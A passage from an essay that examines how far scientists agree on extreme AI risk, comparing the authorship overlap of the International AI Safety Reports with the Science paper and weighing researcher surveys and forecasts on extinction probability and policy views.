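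No government has accepted the AI reports' findings, so the reports have less political authority than an IPCC summary, which a minister can't easily disown once their delegate has approved it. Giving one person the final decision also makes the AI reports easier to dismiss, because a reader who distrusts Bengio's judgement has some reason to discount every chapter, including those he left exactly as the writers drafted them.

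Government approval adds less to the science. Delegates represent their countries, so a summary they have negotiated is better evidence of what governments will accept than of what is true. The lack of a confidence scale is a bigger scientific weakness. Bengio and colleagues call some outcomes "plausible" and others "unlikely", and one official may read "plausible" as 1% while another reads it as 40%. A fixed scale would require the writers to agree on a range or admit that they couldn't. This would take some extra work, but far less than five years.

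### The same seven people

Some of the same people worked on several of these documents, so readers can easily overestimate how many scientists support them. Seven of the *Science* paper's 25 authors have also contributed to at least one edition of the International AI Safety Report.

| | People | *Science* authors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, 2024 | 75 | Bengio, Yao, Song, Zhang, Russell, Mindermann |
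| 2025 report | 96 | the same six and Hinton |
| 2026 report | over 100 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang, Russell, Mindermann |
| UN Panel | 40 | Bengio |

Adding these groups to the *Science* paper's 25 authors gives a total of about 336, but this overstates how many experts have warned about AI because it counts some people more than once. The seven people in the table account for 27 of the 336, so counting each of them once would remove 20 names, or about 6% of the total. Many others, including Narayanan and Nelson, also worked on more than one edition, so the number of different experts is a good deal lower than 336. It is still far larger than seven, and more than nine in ten of the contributors to each edition had not signed the *Science* paper.

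By this count, the documents come from a small core within a much wider group. But the count leaves out how much power each person had. Of the seven, one chaired all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, one was Scientific Lead of the first two, and the rest were Senior Advisers. Five of the seven also convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety or sat on the committee that drafted the first Singapore Consensus. The documents also borrow from one another. For example, the Singapore committee and the UN Panel both drew on the International AI Safety Report.

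Miller discusses a rule from the philosopher Alvin Goldman that helps decide between these readings. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Someone who hears a claim from a colleague and examines it critically before agreeing therefore adds weight, while a guru's followers, who would agree either way, add none. By this rule, Narayanan's support for a finding about AI risk would add more weight than another signature from Hinton, because Narayanan has a record of objecting to claims he thinks are exaggerated.

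The wider group therefore adds real weight to the 2026 report's three core findings, but hardly any to the *Science* paper's warning that AI could escape human control and cause extinction, because nobody asked the group to endorse it. The warning also appears in the International Dialogues and in Bengio's speech at the Security Council, but all three sources come mostly from the same few people.

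### What surveys of researchers show

Solomon would rather collect experts' independent judgements than rely on what they agree on after discussion, because discussion can push a group towards extremes. Surveys collect independent judgements, and they reach researchers who would not be invited to write a report. But respondents may interpret the same question differently, and a small change in wording can change their answers.

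The table compares two large surveys with the newest forecasts from a standing panel of experts.

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | 2023 | June and July 2024 | May and June 2026 |
| Who answered | 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences and journals | 4,260 authors of recent AI papers | an invited panel of experts |
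| Response rate | about 15% | 7.6% | does not apply |
| Question | how likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | what one thing most worries you about AI? | how likely is AI to cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2100? |
| Answer | median 5% | about 3% named existential risk | median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI has changed so much since 2023 that these results are now mainly of historical interest, but people still cite them, sometimes for more than they can support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure, along with the 2023 extinction statement and remarks by Bengio and company leaders,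 as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. But most respondents to that question put the chance below 10%. Some of them may well consider 5% a significant threat, but the figure doesn't show that they do.

An advocate can also truthfully quote either the median or the mean. For the question in the table, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers.

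Who answers a survey can affect the result even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a slightly altered version of the same question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event plainly differ from AI researchers in general, and a milder form of this selection bias could affect any survey that most people ignore. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a researcher who ignored an invitation to the survey by Grace and colleagues and suspected that junior people and those eager to be heard were more likely to reply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents to such surveys analyze the risk carefully.

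The survey is one of the main checks on the *Science* paper's 25 authors, but it isn't fully independent of them either, because one of them, Jan Brauner, co-wrote it. That is no reason to distrust the data.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected to asking researchers for probabilities and instead asked them to name their biggest worry. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

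The question asked what worried researchers most, so naming another risk doesn't mean they dismissed extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% could easily name misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and safety each had a separate category. Adding all of these brings the total to at most 12%. Some of the people who named malicious use may also have been thinking of biological weapons, one of the extreme risks in Bengio's reports. Even so, the result is good evidence that extreme risk wasn't most AI researchers' main worry in 2024.

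O'Donovan and colleagues state a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited). Only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed the answers of about 4%. The survey was in English and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so it is weaker evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Smaller surveys have worse problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is based on about 110 replies, and most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

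The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Pessimists and optimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one on this scale.

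These experts are not a random sample of AI researchers. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the same panel had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 97 people who worked at policy think tanks. This mix suits a question that depends on politics as well as technology, but it means the 10% figure doesn't represent computer scientists' views. The panel finished in June 2026, three months before the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

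### Deserving study, being likely and justifying a policy

People who say that scientists agree about extreme AI risk may mean that it deserves study, that it is likely, or that governments should adopt particular policies. The evidence for agreement is very different for each of these claims.

Scientists are close to a consensus that extreme AI risks deserve study. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing the potential risks of AI should have a higher priority. More than 100 people with very different views contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and even Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. Researchers do stand to benefit from more research, and Grace and colleagues asked about AI risks in general, not just extreme ones. But no large group of scientists appears to be arguing that extreme risks deserve no research.

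The estimated likelihood of an AI disaster depends on how severe the harm is. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, so most of these experts expect a serious disaster. For human extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, the typical estimates are between 2% and 10%, though individual answers vary enormously. Few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. These documents don't show that scientists expect a catastrophe on that scale, or that they have ruled one out.

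Agreement is weakest on policy, where some survey results conflict directly with the *Science* paper. The paper calls for governments to be ready to impose access controls on exceptionally capable systems and to require security that can keep out state-level hackers. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey didn't define "open source", and some respondents may have had weaker models in mind, but a developer can't easily release a model to everyone and also keep it from state-level hackers. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

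Other demands have wider support. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents said that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, which is close to the demand for legal liability in the *Science* paper. A researcher can agree with that without having any opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction.

An estimate of the danger doesn't determine which policy someone will support, because people also disagree about politics and economics. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might support licensing because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose licensing because it could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.
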